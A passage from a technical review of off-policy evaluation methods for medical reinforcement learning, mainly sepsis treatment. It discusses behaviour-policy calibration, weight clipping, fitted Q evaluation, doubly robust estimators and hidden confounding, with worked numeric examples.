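A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives an action a 30% probability, clinicians take that action about 30% of the time. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. If clinicians choose one drug 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a model that assigns them probabilities of 95% and 5% is as accurate as one with the correct probabilities, because both predict the first drug. But if a patient received the second drug, the 5% estimate makes that patient's weight six times too large at a single step.

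Importance weights need probabilities that are right for each kind of patient, including the kinds with few examples. Calibration over the whole population isn't enough either. In the ward, 740 of 1,000 patients went untreated. A model that gives every patient a 74% chance of going untreated is perfectly calibrated on average, but weighting with it gives the same misleading 6.5% mortality as before.

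Some studies report calibration. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), which evaluates a health coach built on a language model, reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. It was 0.157 for the coach's choice of tool and 0.050 for its choice of style. The study scores each conversational turn as a separate decision and doesn't present its results as unbiased estimates of long-run value, so the 0.157 error is less alarming than it would be if it compounded over a long hospital stay.

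### Neural networks against nearest neighbours

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured how errors in the estimated behaviour policy affect off-policy evaluation. They started with a simulated agent that takes 15 steps on a flat map, choosing among five moves at each. Because they knew the true behaviour policy, they could make their estimate of it less accurate and measure the effect. An average absolute error of 0.06 in the probabilities could move the weighted estimate by more than 50% from the one based on the true probabilities.

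They then fitted four behaviour models to sepsis records with the usual 25 treatments. One was a k-nearest-neighbour model, which finds the k most similar recorded states and uses the share of them in which clinicians took each action. To score the models, they used total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distances from the reference probabilities, by severity on the SOFA scale of organ failure, were:

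| Behaviour model | SOFA 0–4 | SOFA 5–9 | SOFA 10–13 | SOFA 14–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.249 | 0.269 | 0.309 | 0.356 |
| Random forest | 0.214 | 0.254 | 0.309 | 0.337 |
| Neural network | 0.213 | 0.246 | 0.399 | 0.426 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.210 | 0.199 |

The neural network was slightly better than logistic regression for the least sick patients and much worse for the sickest, who were a smaller group. Some of its predictions were overconfident, giving nearly all the probability to one treatment when clinicians had chosen different ones.

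These numbers compare each model with an estimate, because nobody knows the true probabilities for real clinicians. Raghu and colleagues built this reference from the 150 most similar states in a held-out test set, with double weight on clinically important features such as lactate. The reference is therefore a nearest-neighbour estimate too, which presumably favours the nearest-neighbour model. The rise in the neural network's error with severity is harder to attribute to the choice of reference, though sparse data make the reference less reliable for the sickest patients.

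A second test doesn't depend on that yardstick. Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two sets, treated clinicians' practice in one set as the target policy, and estimated its value from the other. The correct answer was the average return recorded in the first set. With a random division, the mean squared error of the per-horizon weighted estimate was 2.48 with nearest neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network. When one set contained half of the patients who never received vasopressors and the other contained everyone else, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. A doubly robust estimator gave almost the same error with either behaviour model, because its fitted value model largely determined the result.

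This is better evidence for nearest neighbours, but the test was easy because both target policies were versions of what clinicians already did. The importance weights are less reliable for an agent that departs further from practice.

Sun and Tang followed this advice in their 2025 sepsis study. They also tried a neural network as the behaviour model for evaluation, but reported only the nearest-neighbour results because the network gave low effective sample sizes. A low effective sample size, which results from unequal weights, is an ambiguous reason to reject a model. Overconfident probabilities make the weights more unequal, but heavy smoothing evens them out even if the smoothed probabilities are wrong.

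Sun and Tang chose the number of neighbours by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks the actions clinicians took above those they didn't. It depends only on the ranking, so a model that gives an action a probability of 0.99 when it should give 0.70 can score just as well. The best scores came from the largest number they tried, five times the square root of the number of recorded steps, or several hundred neighbours for a dataset like theirs. A neighbourhood that large may well mix the sickest patients with healthier ones. Sun and Tang acknowledge that the field has no widely accepted standard for judging an estimated behaviour policy.

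The language-model sepsis study shows how sensitive the weights are to details of fitting. Its imitation policy had an effective sample size of 2.46, even though its network had the same architecture as the behaviour model and was trained on the same patients. The two differed in their random starting values and in a temperature setting of 0.7, which makes probabilities more extreme. The study also reports an effective sample size of 500 for the clinicians' policy but notes that this doesn't validate the behaviour model, because the model is being compared with itself.

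### Clipping, flooring and softening

Analysts rarely use raw weights. The common repairs all make the weights more equal, and each changes what the estimate measures.

*Clipping* caps large weights, and *flooring* raises very small fitted probabilities to a minimum. For a deterministic policy and one decision, capping the weights at 5 is the same as flooring the probabilities at 0.2. In the ward, a cap of 5 would reproduce the 11% estimate that came from misjudging the severe cases. A cap of 1.11 would make all untreated patients count equally and give the naive estimate of 6.5%. Lowering the cap moves the estimate closer to a plain average over patients whose care matched the policy.

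Sun and Tang cap a trajectory's weight at 1.438 to the power of its number of steps, which is about 112 for 13 steps. Under their softened policy, a patient who received the recommended treatment at every step reaches the cap if clinicians would typically have chosen that treatment less than about 67% of the time. The cap therefore mostly affects patients whose treatment was recommended by the policy but unusual among clinicians, and these patients provide most of the information about what the agent would change.

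The language-model study floors probabilities at 0.0001 and limits each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20. The floor should seldom matter, because the formula uses only the probabilities of actions that clinicians took. Each time it does apply, the model has given a recorded treatment a probability below 0.0001, so counting those cases would be an easy check on the model. The limit on ratios mattered much more, altering 47% of the ratios for the proposed policy and 89% for an untrained language model. With nearly half its ratios altered, the estimate for the proposed policy no longer describes that policy exactly.

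The study's main estimate, from a doubly robust estimator, was 0.881 with the limit on the ratios and 0.877 without it. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because the effective sample size was 1.9 and much of the estimate came from the fitted value model. A low clipping rate isn't reassuring by itself either, since the limit changed under 1% of the ratios for a random policy whose effective sample size was 1.0.

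*Softening* changes the numerator instead, by giving a deterministic policy some chance of choosing other actions. Tang and Wiens describe a common version in which the policy takes the recommended action with probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the rest, with ε often set at 0.01 by rule of thumb. With 25 treatments, each of the others gets a probability of about 0.0004. A patient who received a common alternative still has almost no weight after one mismatch, so the gain in usable data is small. But if a patient received a treatment that clinicians almost never give, with a fitted probability of 0.0001, the mismatch multiplies their weight by about four, even though the policy didn't recommend that treatment. Sun and Tang's mixture of the policy with clinicians' practice avoids this problem because a mismatch always lowers the weight.

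Tang and Wiens say that the softened policy's value is usually close enough to the original's. In their simulated sepsis task, they used weighted importance sampling to pick among 96 candidate policies, and the picks were best with ε at 0.1 and less consistent when ε was much smaller or larger. This result supports using softening to rank policies, but it is weaker evidence that any one estimate is accurate. Their main data also came from a policy that chose treatments at random, which guarantees far better overlap than hospital data does.

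Mixing in clinicians' practice pulls the estimate towards the clinicians' own value, which understates both the benefit of an agent that is better than clinicians and the harm of a dangerous one. The language-model study took this further at a second hospital, with 571 patients, where it mixed each proposed policy with the fitted behaviour policy. It used the largest share of the proposed policy that kept the effective sample size at 10% or more of the validation patients and no patient above 10% of the total weight, with slightly different limits for very small validation sets. With a single decision, a 20% share of the proposed policy would show exactly 20% of its true advantage or harm. The estimated improvement at this hospital was smaller, and its confidence interval included zero. The mixing alone could have caused some of that shrinkage.

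### When estimated probabilities beat the true ones

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that estimating the behaviour policy can reduce evaluation error, even when the true action probabilities are available.

If clinicians give drug A to each patient with probability 0.5, a sample of 100 patients might include 60 who got it, of whom 48 survived. To evaluate a policy of always giving A, ordinary importance sampling with the true probability counts each of those 48 survivors twice and estimates 96% survival. Using the observed frequency of 0.6 instead corrects for the overrepresentation of A in this sample and gives 80%, the survival rate among patients who got A.

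The correction works only if the analyst fits the behaviour model on the same records used for the evaluation. When Hanna and colleagues fitted it on a separate dataset, the error was high in small samples and approached the error obtained with the true probabilities only as data accumulated. The benefit also depends on the estimator. In the example, weighted importance sampling already gives 80% with the true probability. Fitted probabilities made little difference to this estimator in one of Hanna and colleagues' simulations, in which a point moves towards a goal, but they did help in a simpler grid world.

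Their guarantee holds for large samples and requires the true behaviour policy to be in the family of models the analyst searches. Overfitting is another risk. When they trained a neural network on data from a simulated hopping robot, the value estimates were too high at first because the network gave the recorded actions low probabilities. The estimates ended too low as the network fitted those actions more closely. The network that best predicted held-out actions didn't give the most accurate value estimate.

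*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that using fitted action probabilities reduces variance in large samples. Letting the model use more of the patient's history reduces it further, even if the true behaviour policy uses only the current state. The trade-off is a finite-sample bias whose bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Fitting the probabilities does not reduce the variance of a doubly robust estimator with a correct value model.

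These results are compatible with those of Raghu and colleagues. Fitted probabilities improve the evaluation when they differ from the true ones because of chance imbalances in the sample, but they make it worse when the model is wrong about how clinicians behave. Probabilities estimated from hospital data differ from the true ones for both reasons. Sun and Tang fitted a separate nearest-neighbour model on each part of their data, including the test set, which is consistent with the findings of Hanna and colleagues. The language-model study fitted its behaviour model on the training patients alone, so it loses the correction for chance imbalances. Clinicians also respond to things the records leave out, so in both studies the fitted model may be unable to represent their true policy.

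## Predicting value with a fitted model, and combining models with weights

In the hypothetical ward, filling in the missing outcomes gave the right mortality without any estimate of how clinicians chose treatments. For sequences of decisions, the analyst can likewise fit a model to the records and use it to predict what the target policy would achieve. Patients whose treatment differed from the policy's still help to fit the model, so these estimates usually vary much less from sample to sample than importance-weighted ones. However, Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the estimate is biased if the model is too simple to represent how the system responds, and that analysts generally can't tell from the data how large the bias is.

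Most of these methods use a *Q function*. For a given policy, Q(s, a) is the average return if a patient in state s receives action a and the policy chooses every later treatment.

### Learned simulators

One approach is to build a simulator from the records. The analyst estimates the probability of each next state and the average reward after each state and action. The simulator then draws a starting state from the records, takes the target policy's action, draws the next state from the fitted probabilities, and repeats until the simulated stay ends. The average return over many simulated stays is the estimate of the policy's value. If there are only a few hundred discrete states, the analyst can calculate the expected return under the fitted model exactly, without simulating stays.

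*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* sets out the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how wrong such an estimate can be. Over H steps, the squared error is at most 2H times the sum of the model's one-step prediction losses. These losses are measured on the states and actions the target policy would reach, but a model fitted in the usual way is most accurate on those that clinicians favoured. A good fit to the records therefore mainly guarantees a good estimate of the value of the clinicians' own policy, which the analyst could have obtained by averaging the recorded returns.

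Fitted models can predict value well when the policy that generated the data is close to the target policy. The same paper tests a standard fitted model on simulated HIV treatment, using 50 trajectories from what seems to be a partly randomised version of the target policy. The model's typical error was 6.7% of the true value, compared with 14.6% for weighted per-decision importance sampling and 95% for ordinary importance sampling.

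Errors build up over long trajectories because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. In *RoboFQE*, Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested three video simulators, which generate the camera images a robot would see as it acts. In one benchmark, a robot policy attempting chains of five tasks completed the first two in 91% of runs and all five in 76%. The simulators predicted between 24% and 51% for the first two tasks and 1% or less for all five, which made a good policy look very poor.

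On another benchmark, the most accurate video simulator had a relative error of about 8% on three sets of shorter tasks and 54% on the longest set. That comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because discounting had shrunk the true value on the longest set to 0.029. The simulator's absolute error there was no larger than on the shortest tasks. The chains of five tasks are better evidence that errors accumulate, because their scores weren't discounted.

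### Direct Q estimates

Many learning algorithms produce a Q function as they train the policy. Q-learning, for example, goes through the recorded steps and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where s′ is the state recorded next. The finished policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. A direct Q estimate is the average of that highest Q over the patients' starting states, so it requires almost no extra work.

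The trouble comes from taking the maximum of noisy numbers. Suppose 25 treatments are all equally good for some group of patients, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. Every estimate is right on average, but the algorithm keeps the largest, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\varepsilon_1, \ldots, \varepsilon_{25})\right] \approx 1.97\,\sigma$$

If 50 patients received each treatment and true survival is 79% for all of them, the standard error σ of each estimated survival rate is 5.8 percentage points. The best-looking treatment will then appear to have about 90% survival, although choosing it would not improve survival. With two treatments to choose from, the overestimate would average 0.56σ, and with five it would average 1.16σ.

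Real errors are correlated because a single network estimates all 25 values, and an error that raises or lowers them all together doesn't affect which one is largest. Real treatments also differ in how well they work, which tends to make the overrating smaller. But clinicians rarely use some treatments, and the estimates for those have the largest errors. If survival were known exactly for 24 of the treatments and only ten patients had received the 25th, the highest estimate would still be about five points too high on average.

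The overrating also accumulates, because the maximum at one step is part of the target for the step before. If each step adds 2 points on the ±100 scale, then with γ = 0.95 the total over 13 steps is about 19 points. More data reduces this error, but halving it takes four times as many patients. In the stroke registry, Rhee found direct Q estimates 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q evaluation.

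### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation drops the maximum. It takes the target policy as given and estimates that policy's Q function by repeated regression:

1. Set Q₀(s, a) to zero for every state and action.
2. For each recorded step, compute the target

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s', a')$$

   or simply y = r if the trajectory ends there.

3. Fit a regression that predicts y from s and a. The fitted function is Q_{k+1}.
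4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, or for as many rounds as the longest trajectory has steps.
5. Average the sum of π_e(a | s₀) Q(s₀, a) over the recorded starting states s₀.

In sepsis, where the only reward comes at the end, the model first learns to predict survival from the last recorded state and treatment. Each later round carries that prediction back one step, until it reaches admission. None of the rounds uses the clinicians' action probabilities.

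Fitted Q evaluation avoids the upward bias from picking the highest estimated value only if it uses different records from the training. Suppose the states are discrete and the policy takes the action with the highest Q in each. Fitted Q evaluation on the training records will then reproduce the direct Q estimate exactly, because the policy selects actions whose estimated values were raised by errors, and the same errors are still in the data. In new records, the errors are unrelated to the policy's choices.

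*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* applies the method by training three networks for each target policy, from different random starting values, and averaging their predictions. These networks are separate from the one that helps to choose treatments. Averaging reduces the noise from training, but all three networks would share any bias from the records.

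Repeated regression can also go wrong even when overlap holds and the model can represent the true values. According to *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (Van der Laan and Kallus, 2026), this happens because each regression fits best where the records are densest, but the next round uses its predictions for the actions the target policy takes, which may be rare in the records. Proofs that the method works usually assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that for any function in the model class used in step 2, the same class can also represent the resulting average targets.

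A model with one adjustable number, w, is enough to show the problem. Suppose it gives the first treatment a Q of w, the policy's choice of second treatment a Q of 2w, and every other second treatment a Q of zero. All the true values are zero, so w = 0 is correct. Clinicians make the policy's second choice for 10% of patients, and γ is 0.95. Each round of least-squares regression multiplies any error in w by 1.9/1.4, or about 1.36, so after 13 rounds the error is 53 times its original size. If clinicians made that choice for more than 22.5% of patients, the error would shrink.

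### Actions and outcomes missing from the records

In the second hypothetical hospital, clinicians gave the drug to every severe patient, so any prediction for severe patients without it is an extrapolation. Suppose the analyst's model assumes that the drug changes mortality by the same amount for everyone. The drug makes no difference to mild patients, so the model predicts 40% mortality for untreated severe patients, when the true figure is 80%. It then predicts 22.5% mortality if no one is treated, the same as under the clinicians. Stopping the drug therefore looks harmless, although it would raise mortality to 42.5%. The model fits every recorded group perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the data.

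In a sequential problem, the mistake spreads to earlier steps. If the policy withholds the drug only on the third day, the wrong prediction for that day enters the regression target for the second day, and then the target for the first. The predicted values at admission can therefore be badly wrong even if the records cover patients' first treatments well. A learned policy is especially prone to this error because learning favours actions with high predicted values, whether or not any data supports them.

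The sepsis model of Gottesman and colleagues shows how large the combined error can be. They built a model from the training patients, found the best policy under it, and then used a model to estimate that policy's value. Zero mortality would be worth about 50, but the model gave values up to about 70. A value of 70 would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time.

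Deng and colleagues could measure this kind of error because they used simulated robots and could run each policy to find its true value. They trained fitted Q evaluation on camera images from 50 human demonstrations of each task, plus 25 attempts by partly trained policies. Its relative error across four sets of tasks was 2.3–5.6%, but rose to 19–31% without the attempts by partly trained policies. Human demonstrations nearly always succeed, so almost every regression target came from a state that led to success, which pushed the estimated values up. Hospital records do contain deaths, but very few may have followed the treatment an agent recommends.

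Deng and colleagues also evaluated a policy that moved the robot at random and never succeeded. Its true value was zero, but on one set of tasks the estimates ranged from about 0.18 to 0.25, similar to those for trained policies. On two other sets, they ranged from 0.36 to 0.55. The random policy's actions were unlike anything in the records, so no data kept these estimates near zero. Adding this policy to the comparison cut the correlation between estimated and true values from 0.93 to 0.54 on the first set. They conclude that the method is reliable for policies whose actions stay close to the recorded ones, such as successive versions from the same training run.

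Sparse data can also make a policy look worse than it is. In the chains of five tasks, fitted Q evaluation estimated that the robot would complete all five in 54% of runs, but the true figure was 76%. The records contained few examples of the situations that arise late in a successful chain.

Another cause of underestimation is stopping an episode before its outcome is clear. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, studied robots that keep trying after a mistake, such as dropping a bowl, until they succeed or reach a time limit. The data don't show whether a robot that ran out of time would eventually have succeeded. Standard methods count all such episodes as failures and so undervalue the policy. These episodes came from the policy under evaluation (or, in one task, from a human operator), so the bias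 doesn't depend on a difference between behaviour and target policies.

The correction has two stages. The first estimates values only for states in successful episodes, based on how many steps remained before success. The second looks for similar states in episodes that timed out. If a robot held the bowl correctly at some point in one of these episodes, that state gets the better value it had in successful episodes, and the regression carries that value back to earlier states.

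Wang and colleagues tested the correction on two simulated tasks and on folding a real cloth, using datasets in which half the episodes had timed out. It was better than the other methods at identifying when success was within reach, and on the cloth task it scored more than twice as high as the next best. It was somewhat worse at identifying failures, because some failing attempts look much like successful ones. The correction therefore makes estimates less pessimistic but sometimes too optimistic, which would be undesirable in a safety evaluation.

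### Doubly robust estimators

For a single decision, each recorded patient contributes this amount to a doubly robust estimate:

$$\hat{V}(s) + \rho\left(r - \hat{Q}(s, a)\right), \qquad \hat{V}(s) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s)\,\hat{Q}(s, a)$$

where ρ = π_e(a | s)/π_b(a | s). The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy. The second takes the model's error on the treatment the patient actually received and weights it by how much likelier that treatment is under the target policy.

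If the model is right, the errors average zero, and multiplying them by the wrong weights does no harm. If the weights are right, the weighted errors average exactly the amount by which the model is wrong, so the correction removes its bias. The policy of never treating patients in the ward, with its true mortality of 16%, shows both cases. The wrong model below puts untreated severe mortality at 40% instead of 60%:

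| Outcome model | Assumed share of severe cases left untreated (true share 10%) | Weights alone | Model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| Right | 20% | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong | 20% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Wrong | 2% | 64% | 12% | 32% |

When both parts are wrong, the remaining error for severe patients is a product:

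$$(\text{predicted mortality} - \text{true mortality}) \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{true probability}}{\text{assumed probability}}\right)$$

Modest errors in the model and the weights can combine to give a small error in the estimate, as in the fourth row. But in the last row the weights are five times too large, so the correction overshoots and the estimate is much worse than one from the model alone.

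Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sequences by applying the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end of the trajectory:

$$\hat{V}^{DR}_t = \hat{V}(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat{V}^{DR}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

The value after the last step is zero, and the estimate is the average of the first-step result over all trajectories. Setting the fitted Q to zero everywhere gives per-decision importance sampling. If the action probabilities are correct and neither the target policy nor the fitted Q depends on the records being averaged, the estimator is unbiased no matter how poor the model is. Analysts can ensure this independence by splitting the data, or by *cross-fitting*, which evaluates on each part of the data in turn using a model trained on the rest.

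Even a perfect Q function doesn't remove all the variance. Jiang and Li's variance formula shows that a good model removes the part caused by randomness in clinicians' choice of actions. The randomness in how patients respond remains, and it is still multiplied by the squared importance ratios. In sepsis, two similar patients can receive the same care and have different outcomes, so a survivor with a very large weight can still dominate the estimate.

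This helps explain why adding weights sometimes makes a model's estimate worse. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* reports results for a simulated cart that balances a pole. When trajectories averaged 23 steps, the doubly robust correction cut a standard model's typical error from 0.125 to 0.024. When they averaged 190 steps, it raised the error from 0.75 to 1.79. In another task, in which a car has to climb a hill over about 150 steps, the correction raised the error from 17 to 142.

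The opposite problem arises when the weights have too little influence. For a deterministic policy, ρ is zero at the first treatment that differs from the recommendation, and the recursion stops there. If the only reward is for survival at the end, a patient's real outcome enters the estimate only if every treatment matched. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, fewer than 1% of test patients matched throughout, so the rest contributed only model predictions. Their weighted doubly robust estimator, which also rescales the weights, therefore overestimated the learned policy's value, as the model did. The policy's apparent advantage disappeared when they used weights without a model.

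Where overlap fails completely, the weights can't correct the model's errors. In the second hospital, every severe patient has a weight of zero under a policy of never treating, so the correction affects only mild patients, for whom the model is already right. The doubly robust estimate is therefore 22.5%, the same as the model's.

### Weighting states instead of trajectories

Trajectory weights grow so unequal because they compare entire histories. A patient whose first treatment differs from a deterministic policy's choice gets zero weight from then on, even if they reach a state on the third day that is common under the policy. Another group of estimators compares how common each state is under the two policies, regardless of how patients got there. *Marginalized importance sampling*, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes it, estimates the value as

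$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1} \gamma^t\, \frac{\hat{d}^{\,e}_t(s_{i,t})}{\hat{d}^{\,b}_t(s_{i,t})}\, \rho_{i,t}\, r_{i,t}$$

Here d^b is the share of patients in that state at step t in the records, and d^e is the share expected under the target policy. To estimate d^e, the analyst works forward from the recorded initial states, using single-step ratios to reweight the recorded transitions. Only one action ratio multiplies each reward, instead of a product of ratios over the whole history.

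Predicting value with a fitted model requires the *Markov assumption*, that the current state contains everything about a patient's past that affects what happens next. Trajectory weights don't require this in the same way, since an analyst can calculate them from the full recorded history. Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure, but one has needed high doses of vasopressors for two days to maintain it. If the state leaves out past doses, the estimator treats the two patients as interchangeable and may predict the sicker patient's outcome from the healthier one's. Sepsis studies commonly sort patients into 750 clusters, which could easily hide differences like this.

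Van der Laan and Kallus work with a version for long-running problems, the *occupancy ratio*. It compares the discounted share of time the target policy would spend in each combination of state and action with that combination's share of the records. If ω is this ratio,

$$(1-\gamma)\,V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\left[\omega(s, a)\, r\right]$$

Many earlier methods look for a ratio that satisfies a set of balance conditions, and they need a second family of functions rich enough to detect violations. Van der Laan and Kallus instead fit the ratio in repeated rounds, much as fitted Q evaluation fits values. Their method doesn't require Bellman completeness or explicit action probabilities for the behaviour policy, but the records must cover the states and actions the target policy would reach, and the true ratio must be in the family of functions they fit, or close to it.

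When coverage fails, they count only the rewards a policy would collect before its first uncovered state and action. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value. In the second hospital, with survival scored as 1 and death as 0, the policy of never treating would get a value of 0.475, because only its mild survivors would count, while its true value is 0.575. The method also reports how much of the policy's activity the records cover, which here would be half. But if deaths were scored as 1 instead, the bound would be 2.5% mortality, which is correct as a minimum but badly misleading as an estimate.

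Analysts can also combine a state ratio with a fitted Q function. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) derives an estimator of this kind that is accurate if either the ratio or the Q function is accurate.

### Seven estimators on a problem with a known answer

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares these methods in a simulation loosely based on a programme of home visits to families. A family has one of five levels of functioning, and at each step the policy decides whether to offer an extra visit. The behaviour policy offers one with a probability between 20% and 60%, depending on the family's level. The target policy offers one 90% of the time at the two lowest levels and 10% of the time otherwise. The simulation's rules are known, so the target policy's true value can be calculated exactly. Each result comes from 500 simulated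 datasets. The first two columns of figures are for 2,000 trajectories of 16 steps, and the last is for 500 trajectories of 64 steps:

| Estimator | Bias | Typical error (root mean square) | Typical error at 64 steps, relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | +0.002 | 0.11 | 3% |
| State weighting | +0.006 | 0.21 | 13% |
| Weighted doubly robust | −0.018 | 0.34 | 21% |
| Doubly robust | −0.018 | 0.37 | 124% |
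| Weighted importance sampling | +0.049 | 0.46 | 29% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | +0.003 | 0.60 | 206% |
| Ordinary importance sampling | +0.133 | 1.56 | 285% |

Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased in theory, and its apparent bias here is small enough to be chance. Its problem is high variance. The variance of the trajectory weights rose from 2.8 at a horizon of 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64 steps, while that of the state ratios rose only from 0.13 to 6.3. Simulating 100,000 trajectories wasn't enough to measure the variance of the trajectory weights at 64 steps, because trajectories with enormous weights were too rare to appear. The simulated estimate was lower at 64 steps than at 32, which is impossible for the true variance.

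The fitted model came first under ideal conditions. It used the five true states, the Markov assumption held, and every action had at least a 20% chance in every state. A second experiment, with 500 trajectories of 16 steps, made the value model wrong, the action probabilities wrong, or both:

| Estimator | Value model | Action probabilities | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | Right | Not used | 0.00 | 0.21 |
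| Fitted model | Wrong | Not used | +0.38 | 0.41 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | Not used | Right | −0.06 | 1.14 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | Not used | Wrong | +79.1 | 86.7 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Right | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Right | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Wrong | +0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | +1.71 | 7.86 |

The doubly robust estimator showed no clear bias when only its value model or only its action probabilities were wrong. But with wrong action probabilities, its typical error was about eight times larger, even though its value model was right. An analyst with one dataset gets only one estimate, which could therefore be far from the true value despite the lack of clear bias.

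The wrong fitted model had a smaller typical error than the doubly robust estimator with both parts right, but that ranking depends on the amount of data. The model's bias of 0.38 would remain with any number of trajectories, while the doubly robust error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The two errors would be equal at about 2,000 trajectories. The kind of error also matters for a claim of benefit, because the wrong model overstated the value in almost every dataset and would have produced a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

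In hospital data, nobody knows which row of the table applies, so some researchers report several estimates side by side. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) gives results from a learned simulator, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator. Disagreement among them would be a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from four independent methods. The doubly robust estimator starts from the fitted Q values, and the simulator learns from the same records, so three of the four can share the same mistake about treatments that clinicians seldom gave.

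## Confounding in treatment choices and in the outcome score

An unrecorded confounder can make an estimate badly wrong even when clinicians use every treatment often in every state and every fitted model describes the records perfectly.

### A comparison that comes out backwards

Suppose 1,000 patients share one recorded state. Half are severely ill and half mildly ill, but the state doesn't distinguish them. Clinicians can see the difference at the bedside, and they treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment cuts mortality from 50% to 40% among severe cases and from 15% to 5% among mild ones.

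| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 160 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 5 | 400 | 60 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 165 | 500 | 110 |

Treating everyone would give 22.5% mortality, and treating no one would give 32.5%. But in the records, 33% of treated patients and 22% of untreated patients died, so treatment looks harmful. Mortality under the clinicians is 27.5%, so a policy of never treating appears to prevent between five and six deaths per 100 patients, when it would actually lead to five more.

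More records only narrow the interval around the wrong number, as in the example of the ward with no severity column. The standard error of the 22% estimate is about two percentage points with 1,000 patients and 0.06 percentage points with a million.

The usual warning signs are absent too. Clinicians treated half the patients in this state, so each untreated patient has a weight of 2. The mean weight is 1, the effective sample size is half the cohort, and a behaviour model that gives each patient a 50% chance of treatment is perfectly calibrated. Importance sampling and a fitted outcome model both estimate 22% mortality. A doubly robust estimator also gives 22%, because it corrects the outcome model by its average error in the records, which is zero. Double robustness protects against an error in either the behaviour model or the outcome model, but here both are wrong because the records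 don't include severity. The correct weights are 5 for an untreated severe patient and 1.25 for an untreated mild one. They give 50 × 5 + 60 × 1.25 = 325 deaths per 1,000, but calculating these weights requires knowing who was severe.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, derive the error for any regression on such records. To get the true average outcome of an action, the analyst would have to multiply each recorded outcome by

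$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s, u)}$$

where u is the hidden factor. Ordinary regression leaves this ratio out, and fitted Q evaluation carries the resulting error back to earlier steps.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) trained a sepsis treatment agent on 21,189 intensive care stays in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. When they clustered ordinary measurements into states, patients with and without septic shock often shared a state but received quite different vasopressor doses. Clinicians were evidently using information missing from the states. Liu and colleagues argue that this biases an agent towards too little treatment, because the healthier patients in each state get less treatment and do better.

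Before clustering, they gave more weight to measurements that track treatment and outcome, which reduced the problem by making doses within each state more similar. Even with the improved states, the estimated value of giving no vasopressors and minimal fluids was not significantly different from that of the clinicians' treatment, so some confounding probably remained, unless the treatments do very little.

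In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) point to other sepsis studies in which a policy of giving no drugs scored well under the same evaluation methods that the researchers had used to support their learned policies. Data processing can also create confounding, for example when a time block mixes measurements from before and after a treatment.

### Bounds on the effect of a hidden factor

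An analyst who can't measure the hidden factor can still assume a limit on its influence and work out which policy values remain possible. Namkoong and colleagues extended a model of this kind from single decisions to sequences. They compare two patients who have the same recorded history h but different hidden factors, u and u′. The odds of receiving treatment a instead of a′ may differ between the two by a factor of at most Γ:

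$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid h, u)\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h, u)}{\pi_b(a \mid h, u')\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h, u')} \le \Gamma$$

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example above, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so Γ is 16.

With one decision and two outcomes, the bounds are easy to calculate. Untreated patients had 22% mortality. Nobody knows how the treated half would have fared without treatment, but under the model their odds of death could be at most Γ times higher or lower than those of the untreated half. The same reasoning applies to treating everyone:

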